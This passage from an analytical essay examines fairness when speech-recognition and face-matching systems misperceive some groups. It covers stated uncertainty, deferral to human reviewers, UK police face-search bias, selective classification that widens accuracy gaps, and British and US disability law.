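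Later work supports the general picture but does not replicate the experiment. In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 speakers of under-represented dialects in four parts of the United States. When a system failed to understand them, 83% repeated themselves and 50% stopped using the technology. Overall, 27% said self-consciousness about their speech was a problem, ranging from 17% in Atlanta to 44% in Tucson. One participant wrote, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language".

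The survey did not randomly vary the error rate or include speakers of mainstream American English, so it can't confirm that the same errors affect groups differently. It does show why an operator should not treat fewer complaints as success, since the people who had the most trouble may have stopped calling. One speaker with an African accent interviewed in *It's not a representation of me* (2025) gave up on a voice assistant after repeated failures.

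Transcription errors can also change what other people think of the speaker. In an experiment in *Lost in Transcription* (2026), people who watched talks rated both the speaker and the content lower when the subtitles contained errors. A receptionist who reads a garbled request might also think less of the patient. Marking the doubtful words as the software's guesses could help by showing the receptionist where the confusion came from.

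### Talking about the input, the system or the person

A general notice such as "I can make mistakes" is true on every call, so callers can't use it to judge how likely the agent is to have misheard them. Someone the agent mishears 5% of the time gets the same warning as someone it mishears 45% of the time. The notice also doesn't identify which part of the request to check.

"I did not catch the street name" is more useful because the caller learns what the problem is and how to fix it. An operator can also check such statements against recordings. But the agent can make them only about errors it detects.

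The agent should also make clear that the mistake is its own. In a 2021 study by Cuadra and colleagues, cited by Wenzel and colleagues, people responded better to an assistant that admitted a mistake and tried to repair it than to one that only said "Sorry, I didn't get that". Participants in Wenzel and Kaufman's workshops wrote messages in which the assistant took the blame, but some disliked personal praise from a company's product, and one called it "very agitating". A short "I misheard the date" is therefore safer than an apology followed by compliments.

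A harder question is whether the agent should mention the person's group, for instance by saying "I often misunderstand people with your accent". Wenzel and colleagues suggest that an assistant could acknowledge that it understands some groups less well. The best argument for this is that callers may otherwise blame themselves. One of Liang and Wassink's participants in Tucson asked, "why am I the only one struggling with this". Someone who hears only "Sorry, I didn't catch that" can't tell from that that the software fails many other people too.

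But to make such a statement, the agent has to guess the caller's group, and may guess wrong. Even a correct guess may be unwelcome. Some of Wenzel and Kaufman's participants regarded comments about their cultural heritage as an invasion of privacy. Those comments were meant to be friendly, so the finding applies only indirectly to a statement about accuracy. Nobody in either study heard an assistant make such a statement.

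An operator can publish error rates by accent and disability, along with instructions for reaching a person. Callers can then decide whether the figures apply to them, so the agent doesn't have to guess. During a call, the agent could say after a second failure, "This system misunderstands some voices more than others. I can send you a text or put you through to reception." This wording describes a fault in the system and makes no claim about who the caller is.

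### How stated doubt changes reliance

A statement of uncertainty helps only if it leads people to check the right things. In 2024, Kim and colleagues tested how people respond when a language model opens its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...". *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports that these phrases changed how much people trusted and relied on the model, but that the effect depended heavily on the exact wording.

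*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites that study and a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can improve trust, satisfaction and task accuracy. Reliability matters because an agent that is overconfident about a group of callers will sound certain when those callers most need to check.

Warren and colleagues tested several ways to show confidence, as well as links to sources, on 5,151 people who read a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The indicators had a small effect on how people judged the chatbot, and the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw.

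Interviews with eight users suggest one reason the effects were small. Some read a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others read it as the share of the answer that was right. One person thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

These readings lead to very different conclusions about a transcript. An agent might say it is "85% confident" in a 20-word message. If this means that each word has an 85% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the whole message has only about a 4% chance of being right. Saying "I'm not sure about the medicine's name" avoids the ambiguity and tells the caller what to check.

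An agent's questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use a chatbot for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. The chatbot first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. It gave each person three answers, two of which broke a requirement the person had been given, such as a deadline or a budget.

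People who had answered the chatbot's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking its answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were more likely to accept an error on a topic the chatbot had asked about. For example, if it had asked whether they wanted to install the lock themselves, they might be less likely to notice that the installation would miss the deadline.

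The study used typed conversations and questions about preferences, so the effect may differ when an agent asks because it misheard. If the effect carries over, it will reduce the benefit of asking. Suppose a question cuts an agent's errors from 20% to 10% of requests, but callers then notice only 20% of the errors instead of 50%. Unnoticed errors would fall only from 10% to 8% of requests. If callers stopped noticing errors altogether, unnoticed errors would stay at 10%.

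After asking its question, an agent should read back the details that matter, including those it did not ask about. If it has just asked a caller to spell a surname, the caller may assume that it has the right date. Reading back "Cancel Tuesday the thirtieth, for Okafor" lets the caller catch an error in either. A long summary could be hard to follow, particularly for someone with dementia or aphasia, so the agent should include only the details that would make the action wrong if it had misheard them.

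### When the person cannot check

All these repairs assume that the person knows the right answer. A caller can reject a wrong date because they know which one they meant. But a blind person who asks an app to read a medicine label usually doesn't know what the label says, so they can't answer if the app asks "Is it 5 milligrams or 50?"

Stated uncertainty is also harder to act on for someone who can't check the answer. In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, Warren and colleagues found that most check answers at least some of the time, mainly by looking for information elsewhere or inspecting sources. Someone who can't see a medicine label may have nothing to compare the answer with. If the agent says "I am 70% sure it says 50 milligrams", that person has to choose between taking a risk and doing without the medicine.

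The agent should describe the obstacle and suggest a way round it. For example, it could say, "I can see the name of the medicine, but glare covers the dose. Could you tilt the bottle away from the light?" This is like asking a caller to repeat only the words it missed. If the second picture is no better, the agent can try the barcode or offer to connect the person with a pharmacist. It should not fill in the usual dose for that medicine, because the person can't tell a plausible guess from a reading of the label.

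A deaf person who relies on captions has a similar problem, since they can't check the words against the sound. The captions can mark a name as doubtful, but the reader can't say what the name was, so the agent should ask the speaker. If it asks the reader to confirm a guess, a "yes" adds no evidence that the guess is right.

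## Does passing the case to a human protect the person?

When an agent keeps mishearing a caller, or the person can't check what it perceived, the agent can pass the case to a human. This helps if the human perceives that person better than the agent does. The human also has to assess the case independently, because a reviewer who approves whatever the agent guessed only adds delay.

### Learning to defer

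Learning to defer means training a system to choose, case by case, between its own prediction and a human's. Chow's rule gives abstaining the same cost in every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced that fixed cost with the human's own errors. For each case *i*, let *yᵢ* be the right answer, *mᵢ* the machine's prediction and *hᵢ* the human's. Let *sᵢ* be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it keeps the case. With a fee *γ* for the human's time, the loss is

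*L* = Σᵢ [(1 − *sᵢ*) ℓ(*yᵢ*, *mᵢ*) + *sᵢ* (ℓ(*yᵢ*, *hᵢ*) + *γ*)],

where ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The system pays for the machine's mistakes on the cases it keeps, and for the human's mistakes plus the fee on the cases it passes on. If every mistake costs 1, the loss is lowest when the system defers wherever the machine's chance of error exceeds the human's by more than *γ*.

Deferring is a yes-or-no choice, which is hard to train by small adjustments. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, dealt with this by adding "defer" to the list of possible answers. If the system gives the right answer a probability of *p*(*y*) and deferring a probability of *p*(defer), the loss on one training example is

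−log *p*(*y*) − **1**[*h* = *y*] log *p*(defer).

The term **1**[*h* = *y*] is 1 if the human was right and 0 otherwise, so the system is rewarded for deferring only on examples the human got right. Mozannar and Sontag proved that with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this loss leads to the best rule, which is to defer when the human is more likely than the system to be right.

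The next table covers the callers in groups A and B again and adds invented error rates for two places the agent could send those callers.

| Callers | Number | Agent wrong | Local receptionist wrong | Distant call centre wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Group B | 100 | 45% | 10% | 50% |

Suppose *γ* is 0.1, so a transfer adds a tenth as much loss as a mistake. The agent should handle group A's calls itself, because transferring them would raise the expected loss from 0.10 to 0.15 per call. Sending group B's calls to the local receptionist lowers the expected loss from 0.45 to 0.20 per call and reduces total mistakes from 135 to 100.

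If group B goes to a distant call centre whose staff don't know the accent, total mistakes rise to 140. Under the rule, the agent should therefore keep these callers, even though it gets almost half their requests wrong. These callers need a third option, such as typing.

An operator who measures only the average accuracy of staff would miss this, because the call centre is wrong on 9.5% of all calls, which looks far better than the agent's 45% error rate for group B. Training a system to defer therefore requires human decisions on cases from each group, along with the right answers, and few organisations collect both.

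Madras and colleagues found that passing cases to a human could make decisions more accurate or fairer, even when the human was biased or inconsistent. But they simulated the humans, and simulated humans don't get tired or change their answers after seeing the machine's.

### The face search on the Police National Database

British police use a face-matching system that passes every case to a human. Software compares a photograph of an unknown person, from CCTV or a doorbell for example, with about 19 million custody images, which police take of people they detain, and lists the most similar faces. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), a trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer checks any match, and police treat the result as intelligence, meaning a lead that needs other support before they act on it.

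The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned a test of the software, a Cognitec product from 2020. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the results. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets to search a database of about 180,000 custody images, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women.

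The software ranked the right face first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches when the volunteer was in the database, but every face it returned was wrong when the volunteer was absent. Police can reduce such errors by setting a similarity threshold. The false-positive rate in the next table is the share of searches for absent people that still returned at least one face.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
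|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, the rate was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men. Nearly all of the difference came from Black women, whose rate was 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women. Black women's rate was about 100 times white women's, but that ratio is imprecise because white women had roughly one false positive in 800 searches. The difference between white people and the other two groups is much too large to be due to chance.

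At a threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false positives, but it found only 87% of the Black volunteers who were in the database, compared with 91% of white and 98% of Asian volunteers. So the strictest setting shifted the disadvantage from false positives to missed matches, which matter to victims whose attackers the police fail to identify.

A false positive harms someone in the database, usually a person of the same ethnicity and sex as the person in the photograph. The laboratory estimated which groups these people would come from if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men would be 27% of the wrong top candidates but about 7% of the arrests counted, and white men would be 29% of the candidates but 69% of the arrests. The real database doesn't hold equal numbers from each group, so the real shares will differ.

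The people at risk are not present when the search happens and may never learn of it. They can't correct the software the way a misheard caller might, so their protection depends on the reviewers.

### A threshold raised and lowered again

In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey used internal documents to trace how police responded to the bias. Police chiefs learned of it in September 2024, more than a year before the test report came out. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month.

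The Home Office and the council refused to tell the reporters which threshold police now use. According to the Home Office's summary, the operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches for someone in the database. In the laboratory's test, a threshold of 0.80 achieved 99.0% and one of 0.85 only 97.4%, which suggests that police use 0.80 or lower. The false-positive rate may be higher in practice than in the test, because the police database is about 100 times as large as the test database.

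It is unclear how many useful leads the higher threshold removed. In the test, even raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed only about 7% of the correct matches. If real searches behaved the same way, most of the matches that disappeared in 2024 were false. But the volunteers' photographs were in focus and generally good, although the lighting varied. Blurred CCTV stills may produce much lower scores for the right person, in which case the higher threshold also removed many correct matches. Police could have settled this by following up a sample of the lost matches before they reversed the order.

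### What the reviewers did

The Home Office responded to the test by saying that trained users had always checked every possible match and that police had reissued the guidance. It had also bought a new algorithm and asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to inspect how forces use these searches. But the laboratory had excluded human review from its test, so its report provided no evidence that reviewers corrected the bias.

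Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes the inspectorate's November 2026 finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence" (RFR, or retrospective facial recognition, searches stored images). Some investigators did too little to corroborate a match before acting on it. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that users had submitted photographs that were blurred or showed several faces, and that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

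These findings show that the safeguard sometimes fails, but not how often, because they refer only to "some investigators". In the police's favour, Wilding and Boffey report that forces had recorded no wrongful arrests from searches of this database as of November 2025. However, nobody knows how many people police had questioned after a false match, and DIGIT reports that the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners said the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design".

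Even fairly good review can leave the bias in place. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for Black women and 1,000 for white women, none of whom are in the database. At the error rates measured for a threshold of 0.80, the software returns wrong faces in about 99 searches for Black women and 1 for white women. If reviewers reject 90% of the false matches in each group, about 10 and 0.1 remain. Review has prevented most of the harm, but Black women still face about 100 times as many errors as white women. The ratio falls only if reviewers are better at rejecting false matches of Black women than of white women.

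Police reviewers may be worse at matching faces of another race than faces of their own. Meissner and Brigham (2001), in *Thirty Years of Investigating the Own-Race Bias in Memory for Faces*, combined the results of 39 articles and found that people were about 1.6 times as likely to wrongly recognise a face of another race as a face of their own race. Those studies tested memory, whereas police reviewers compare two photographs side by side, which is easier, so the effect on them may be smaller.

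A second reviewer adds less protection if they know what the first one decided. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), volunteers rated how similar two faces were. Their ratings shifted towards "same person" when a label said that a computer or a human had already judged the faces to be the same, and the two sources had about the same effect. If a reviewer has seen the first decision, their agreement with it is therefore weak evidence that a match is right.

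Police in New York have had similar failures. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* describes the arrest of Trevis Williams in April 2025 after a face search. Williams is 6 feet 2 inches tall, and the suspect was 5 feet 6. A reviewer comparing two faces can't see height, but an investigator with the witness's description could have ruled Williams out. *Biometrics* (2026), by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, reports that about a third of some 26,000 New York searches never got the required supervisor's check.

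### When human review works

The argument for human review is strongest when the reviewers are skilled and judge independently. White and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on lists of similar faces from a system that screens passport applications. Students made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better. Specially trained facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate. The officers' results are a reason to test reviewers instead of relying on their experience.

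In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips and colleagues (2018) had examiners and algorithms rate the same difficult pairs of photographs. Averaging one examiner's rating with the best algorithm's was more accurate than averaging two examiners' ratings. The examiners had not seen the algorithm's rating, so examiner and algorithm could offset each other's mistakes. Police operators usually start from a list the software has already chosen, so they lose some of that benefit.

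Humans can also use evidence that the software doesn't have. A receptionist may recognise a regular patient's voice, know the local street names or ring back on a better line. If the agent's errors come from an unfamiliar accent, a local receptionist is likely to do much better. A human who only hears a recording that nobody could understand won't help, though one who speaks to the caller might.

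### Valid help that widens a gap

A system can give the human a short list of possible answers instead of handing over the whole decision. Conformal prediction produces lists that contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. In a randomised trial, Cresswell and colleagues found that people were more accurate with these lists than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often (*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, 2024).

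Their later paper, *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested whether the lists helped equally across groups. People used such lists to classify images, text and recorded speech, and the researchers compared how much accuracy improved for different groups of people in the material. The lists could widen the gap between groups. The gap grew more when each group had its own cut-off, set so that the lists were equally likely to contain the right answer for every group, than when all groups shared one.

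This happens because the system needs longer lists for the group it perceives less well, and a long list is less useful. Suppose a receptionist working from recordings gets 70% of postcodes right for both groups of callers. The agent then supplies lists that contain the right postcode 90% of the time for each group, with one postcode per list for group A and four for group B. If the receptionist always accepts the single postcode, accuracy for group A rises to 90%. If they choose correctly from 80% of the four-postcode lists that contain the right one, accuracy for group B rises to 72%. Both groups benefit, but accuracy is now 18 points higher for group A.

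Cresswell and colleagues propose making the lists the same length for both groups, which reduced the gap in their experiments. But a shorter list for group B will more often leave out the right answer, so the receptionist must be free to reject the whole list. For a telephone agent, it may be better for the receptionist to spend time on group B, for instance by ringing those callers back.

### Waiting time and staff

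Human review takes time, and the software is often used to save time. The Home Office's *Police use of Facial Recognition* (2023) says that identifying someone from an image takes about 14 days without the tool and minutes with it. An investigator who then spends two days looking for other evidence loses some of the time saved, so the check is tempting to skip.

A lower match threshold gives reviewers more false matches to catch and less time to check each list of possible matches. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) cites inspectorate figures of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. That is about 590 lists a day. If an operator and an investigator each spent ten minutes on every list, the work would fill about 45 full-time jobs. At the 14% rate that followed the higher threshold in 2024, the same number of searches would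 produce about 112 lists a day, and reviewers could spend five times as long on each.

When staff are scarce, an agent should transfer the cases where a human would improve the result most, which are not always the cases it is least sure about. Suppose the agent gets 60% of requests wrong on very bad phone lines and a receptionist would get 50% wrong, while for callers with an unfamiliar accent the agent gets 45% wrong and the receptionist would get 10% wrong. Transferring 100 calls from bad lines would prevent 10 mistakes, and transferring 100 calls from people with the accent would prevent 35. An agent that ranks calls only by its own confidence would transfer the calls from bad lines first.

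Callers the agent transfers also have to wait. If the queue is 20 minutes long, someone the agent mishears on every call will wait 20 minutes each time, while most callers finish at once. Some will hang up before they reach anyone, and the transfer won't have protected them. An operator can offer to call back, and should count a transfer as successful only when the person has reached someone and completed the request.

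### What should travel with the case

A human can correct an agent's perception only if the handover includes more than the agent's conclusion. When an agent passes a phone call to a receptionist, the receptionist needs the recording, a note of which words are doubtful, and any alternatives the recogniser considered. They should also see which details the caller has confirmed, so that someone who finds speaking difficult doesn't have to start again. A note such as "Two failed attempts at the postcode" gives the receptionist enough to act on, without a guess about the caller's accent or disability.

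For a face search, the reviewer needs the original photograph, its quality, the threshold, and a reminder that the person may not be in the database. They should also know how often the software returns false matches at that threshold, and that the rate is much higher for some groups. The investigator also needs facts that could exclude the candidate, such as their height or where they were at the time. The words "intelligence, not evidence" should appear on the result itself, because the inspectorate's findings suggest that training had not reached every investigator.

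The order in which reviewers see this information also matters. An operator can have a receptionist listen to the doubtful words before reading the transcript, and a second face reviewer can record a judgement before seeing the first one's. Disagreements go to a third person. This takes longer than approving a suggestion, so an organisation with few staff may have to reserve it for cases where a mistake could lead to an arrest or the wrong medicine.

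## When is it fair to decline, and what is owed to the person declined?

An agent that declines whenever it is unsure makes fewer mistakes on average, but it can also widen the gap between the people it perceives well and those it perceives badly. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this in five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. As their models abstained more, average accuracy rose in all five, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy gained less than the others and sometimes lost accuracy.

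In one test, a model judged whether one sentence follows from another. When it abstained on half of all cases, its accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 65% to 75%, while its accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%. In another test, a model judged hair colour from photographs, and its accuracy for the worst-served group fell as it abstained more.

### A better average and a wider gap

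As an invented example, suppose a telephone agent takes calls from 1,000 people with a familiar accent and 1,000 with an unfamiliar one. When it acts on every request, it gets 90% right for the familiar accent and 70% for the unfamiliar one. The operator then sets a confidence threshold below which the agent declines.

| Callers | Accuracy before | Served after | Right | Wrong | Selective accuracy |
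|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar accent | 90% | 800 | 768 | 32 | 96% |
| Unfamiliar accent | 70% | 400 | 272 | 128 | 68% |
| All | 80% | 1,200 | 1,040 | 160 | 87% |

The agent now declines six in ten callers with the unfamiliar accent, and it gets slightly more of the remaining requests wrong than before. The change still looks like a success on average, because overall accuracy rises from 80% to about 87%.

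For the familiar accent, the agent was right on 96% of the calls it kept and would have been right on 66% of those it declined. For the unfamiliar accent, it was right on 68% of the calls it kept and would have been right on 71% of those it declined. A high confidence score is therefore good evidence that the agent heard a familiar accent correctly, but for the unfamiliar accent it goes with slightly lower accuracy.

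Jones and colleagues compared their models with a benchmark that makes the same total number of right and wrong predictions but spreads them over the groups at random. In this example, the benchmark would keep 65% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones in each group. 575 callers with the unfamiliar accent would then get an answer, and 79% of those answers would be right. The real models did substantially worse than their benchmarks for the worst-served group. Operators can't use the benchmark on live calls, because it requires knowing which answers are right, but they can calculate it afterwards from a sample of checked calls.

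### Why accuracy can fall

Jones and colleagues explain the fall with a quantity they call the margin. If a model's answer is right, the margin equals its confidence, and if the answer is wrong, the margin is minus its confidence. For a choice between two answers, they define confidence as

½ ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)],

where *p* is the probability the model gives to its chosen answer. A right answer at *p* = 0.9 therefore has a margin of about +1.1, and a wrong answer at the same *p* has a margin of −1.1.

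With a threshold of τ, the model abstains on every case whose margin lies between −τ and τ. If *F* is the share of cases with a margin below a given value, selective accuracy is

*A*(τ) = [1 − *F*(τ)] / [*F*(−τ) + 1 − *F*(τ)].

Accuracy is the number of confident right answers divided by the number of all confident answers, right or wrong. Raising the confidence threshold τ removes the least confident cases first, so its effect on accuracy depends on how many right and wrong answers remain.

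If the margins form a bell curve centred above zero, the right-hand tail is thicker and accuracy rises as the model abstains more, whereas accuracy falls if the centre is below zero. Jones and colleagues proved this for a broad family of symmetric distributions, in which the centre is above zero when the model's accuracy without abstention is above 50%.

A group that starts at 70% can still lose accuracy if its distribution is lopsided, with a long tail of confident errors. Two of the five datasets had a worst-served group of roughly this kind, and its accuracy first rose and then fell. In one of them, the task was to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may not have been treated yet.

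The study did not test speech, but a recogniser that transcribes "pen" as "pin" with high confidence will let that error through at almost any confidence threshold, while declining calls it transcribed correctly but with less confidence.

### Four remedies

The most direct remedy is to improve perception for the worst-served group before letting the model abstain. Jones and colleagues retrained their models with group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the average error of whichever group currently has the highest. This made accuracy much more similar across groups. Abstaining then improved accuracy for the worst-served group in every dataset, though small gaps remained in two. The developer has to know which group each training example belongs to, but the finished model works without group information.

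The sufficiency criterion is a condition on the confidence score. It holds if, once we know the agent's confidence, learning the caller's group would tell us nothing more about whether the agent is right:

*P*(right | confidence, group) = *P*(right | confidence).

An agent whose confidence is calibrated within each group meets this condition. The accuracy of the calls it keeps in a group then equals their average confidence. Dropping the least confident calls cannot lower that average, so accuracy could not fall from 70% to 68%. *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* (Lee et al., 2021) proves that the sufficiency criterion can ensure that abstaining improves performance for every group, and develops a training method based on it. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) proves a similar result for models that predict numbers.

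However, sufficiency doesn't guarantee that the agent serves many people in each group. Suppose the agent learns to state an accurate confidence of 0.7 on every call from someone with the unfamiliar accent. With a threshold of 0.8, it will decline all 1,000 of those calls, even though its confidence is fair in this technical sense.

*Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention* (Casacuberta and Kanade, NeurIPS 2025) addresses abstention rates directly. Its method starts with a multicalibrated predictor for yes-or-no questions, then uses a version of Chow's rule to decide whether to answer or abstain in each case. An operator can later change the penalties for errors and abstentions without retraining the predictor.

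For example, suppose an agent must judge whether a caller needs an urgent appointment. A wrong answer has a loss of 1, and abstaining has a loss of 0.3 if the call is urgent and 0.1 if it isn't. If the probability of urgency is *p*, the expected loss is 0.1 + 0.2*p* for abstaining, *p* for answering "no", and 1 − *p* for answering "yes". The agent should abstain when *p* is between 0.125 and 0.75.

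Under the paper's fairness guarantee, overall error stays below a small limit, ε, and the agent abstains in each listed group at most ε more often than the best rule for that group from a fixed collection. The groups can overlap.

Both promises are weaker for small groups. If ε is 1% of all calls and a group makes 5% of them, all the allowed errors could fall on that group, and the agent could be wrong on 20% of that group's calls. The guarantee also permits unequal abstention, because the best available rule may abstain far more for one group than for another. Casacuberta and Kanade tested their methods only on synthetic data, and the methods require someone to list the groups in advance.

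Separate thresholds for each group are simpler. They can equalise either coverage or selective accuracy if the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones in both groups. In the telephone example it doesn't, so a stricter threshold for the unfamiliar accent would mainly turn away more people. The operator also has to know each caller's group during the call, and guessing it causes problems of its own.

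Ignoring group membership also has drawbacks. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) points out that a single threshold for everyone typically can't satisfy the three main fairness criteria, of which sufficiency is one. Its method for achieving sufficiency in the final decisions takes group membership as an input and may involve a random draw. The agent could then treat two callers with the same score differently by chance, which would be hard to explain to the one it declined.

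*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that abstaining when confidence is low penalises small subgroups, because having little data about them lowers confidence. It proposes deciding their cases from evidence about the larger groups they belong to, and abstaining only where the data rule out every fixed prediction. An agent that did this would serve more speakers of a rare dialect, but it would serve them badly if their dialect differs from that of the larger group.

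### Equal coverage or equal accuracy

In the telephone example, the agent cannot serve callers with the unfamiliar accent as often and as accurately as callers with the familiar one. To match the familiar accent's coverage of 80% and selective accuracy of 96%, it would have to serve 800 of the 1,000 callers with the unfamiliar accent and get 768 of them right. It perceives only 700 of the 1,000 correctly, so it would fall short however it chose whom to serve.

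The agent could achieve equality at a lower level, for instance by serving 600 callers from each group with 95% accuracy. It would then turn away 330 callers with the familiar accent whom it had heard correctly. Among callers with the unfamiliar accent, it would have to serve 570 of the 700 it heard correctly and only 30 of the 300 it misheard. To do that, it would need very reliable confidence scores for the callers whose scores tend to be least reliable.

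The general relation is

*a* = *cs* + (1 − *c*)*r*,

where *a* is a group's accuracy without abstention, *c* is coverage, *s* is selective accuracy and *r* is the accuracy the agent would have had on the calls it declined. If two groups have the same *c* and *s* but *a* differs by 20 points, then at a coverage of 60% *r* must differ by 50 points. If *r* has to be equal as well, there is no solution. This is a case of a known result, which *Enhancing Fairness through Reweighting* (2024) summarises: equal rates of a decision and sufficiency can't both hold when the underlying rates differ between groups. Here the decision is to act, and the underlying rate is how often the agent perceives the person correctly.

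The operator therefore has to choose which inequality to accept until perception improves. Equal selective accuracy matters more when a mistake could injure someone, and equal coverage matters more when mistakes do little harm and the service is important. Neither measure includes what happens to people after the agent declines. It is better to compare the share of each group that eventually gets the right result, by any route, and how long that takes.

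### Is a mistake worse than a refusal?

People who favour declining argue that a wrong action usually does more harm than no action. A patient whose request is refused knows that it hasn't been met, but if the agent misunderstands the request, the patient may not find out until the wrong medicine arrives. Research on selective classification makes a similar assumption. Jones and colleagues describe the method as suited to settings "where errors are costly but abstentions are manageable", because a human expert can take over.

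The opposing argument is that refusals concentrated on one group amount to exclusion, even if each one is sensible. EU lawmakers accepted a version of this argument in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act. They warned in its recitals that biased tools for assessing permit and licence applications can "effectively prevent certain groups from accessing public services".

The telephone example can show when each side is right. Let a right action be worth 1 to the caller, and let a wrong one cost *C*. A declined caller ends up with some value *V*, which depends on what happens next. For callers with the unfamiliar accent, the threshold prevents 172 mistakes, but it also prevents 428 right actions and leaves 600 people with *V*. It makes the group better off if

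172*C* + 600*V* > 428.

The next table gives the smallest *C* at which declining is worthwhile, and does the same calculation for the familiar accent.

| What happens to a declined caller | *V* | Familiar accent | Unfamiliar accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A receptionist takes over at once | 0.9 | Any *C* | Any *C* |
| Someone rings back the next day | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Nothing, and no harm follows | 0 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
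| The caller goes without care they needed | −1 | 4.9 | 6.0 |

If a receptionist is ready to take over, declining is right even when mistakes are trivial. If the caller would otherwise go without care, declining is right only when a mistake is at least about six times as bad as a success is good. In every row with a threshold, it is higher for the unfamiliar accent, because the agent's refusals are worse at picking out the calls it would get wrong. Those callers may also have a lower *V*, for instance if they have both impaired speech and trouble typing and the alternative is an online form.

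*C* is high when a mistake is irreversible, as with many payments, and low when it is easy to fix. If the agent books the wrong day but sends a text that lets the patient change it, fixing the mistake takes a minute.

Refusals can be irreversible too. If a caller may be describing chest pain and the agent understood only half the words, ending the call could lead to a death, while putting through someone who turns out to have indigestion takes a few minutes of a nurse's time. The agent should therefore put the call through even on weak evidence. Similarly, if a fingerprint scanner at a food distribution point fails to recognise a registered refugee, turning them away may mean they miss a meal, while accepting someone by mistake may mean losing one ration.

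The case for declining is strongest when a mistake would harm someone outside the encounter. For example, a police search could falsely match an innocent person, who gains nothing from the search.

The number of times each person is refused also matters. If callers with the unfamiliar accent ring four times a year and the agent declines 60% of their calls at random, 13% of them will be refused every time. At a 20% refusal rate, about 1 in 600 will be. The real shares are probably higher, because the cause of a refusal recurs when the same person calls again. Each refusal also adds to the distress of repeated failure.

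These calculations suggest that an operator owes anyone the agent declines another route that works for them and takes about as long as the service other people get. They should hear promptly that the agent will not do the task, so they don't leave thinking it has, and any details they have confirmed should carry over to the other route. They should also have a way to avoid the same refusal next time, such as the list of numbers that go straight to a receptionist. An operator that can offer none of this has little justification for letting the agent decline, and strong reasons not to make the agent the only way to get service. Records of refusals also matter, because an operator could use doubt as a pretext for turning away unwanted customers.

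### Disability law in Britain and the United States

In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments where their usual practice puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage. The duty is anticipatory, so a doctor's surgery must consider callers with impaired speech before one of them rings. It can't charge the caller for the adjustment. Whether an adjustment is reasonable depends on factors such as its cost and how well it would work. A direct line to a receptionist is cheap and effective, so a surgery would find it hard to justify refusing one to a patient with fragmented speech after a stroke. An adjustment may not be enough if almost no patients have heard of it.

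The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 places similar duties on state and local governments and on businesses open to the public. They have to make reasonable modifications to their practices and communicate effectively with disabled people, unless this would fundamentally change the service or impose an undue burden. Regulations under the Act require automated telephone systems to work in real time for people who use text telephones or relay services. That rule helps a deaf caller who types, but someone with slurred speech who talks to the agent directly would have to rely on the general duties.

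Neither Act sets a maximum error rate for speech recognition. A claim would depend on whether the person could use the service, which fits the argument above that an alternative route matters more than the agent's accuracy.

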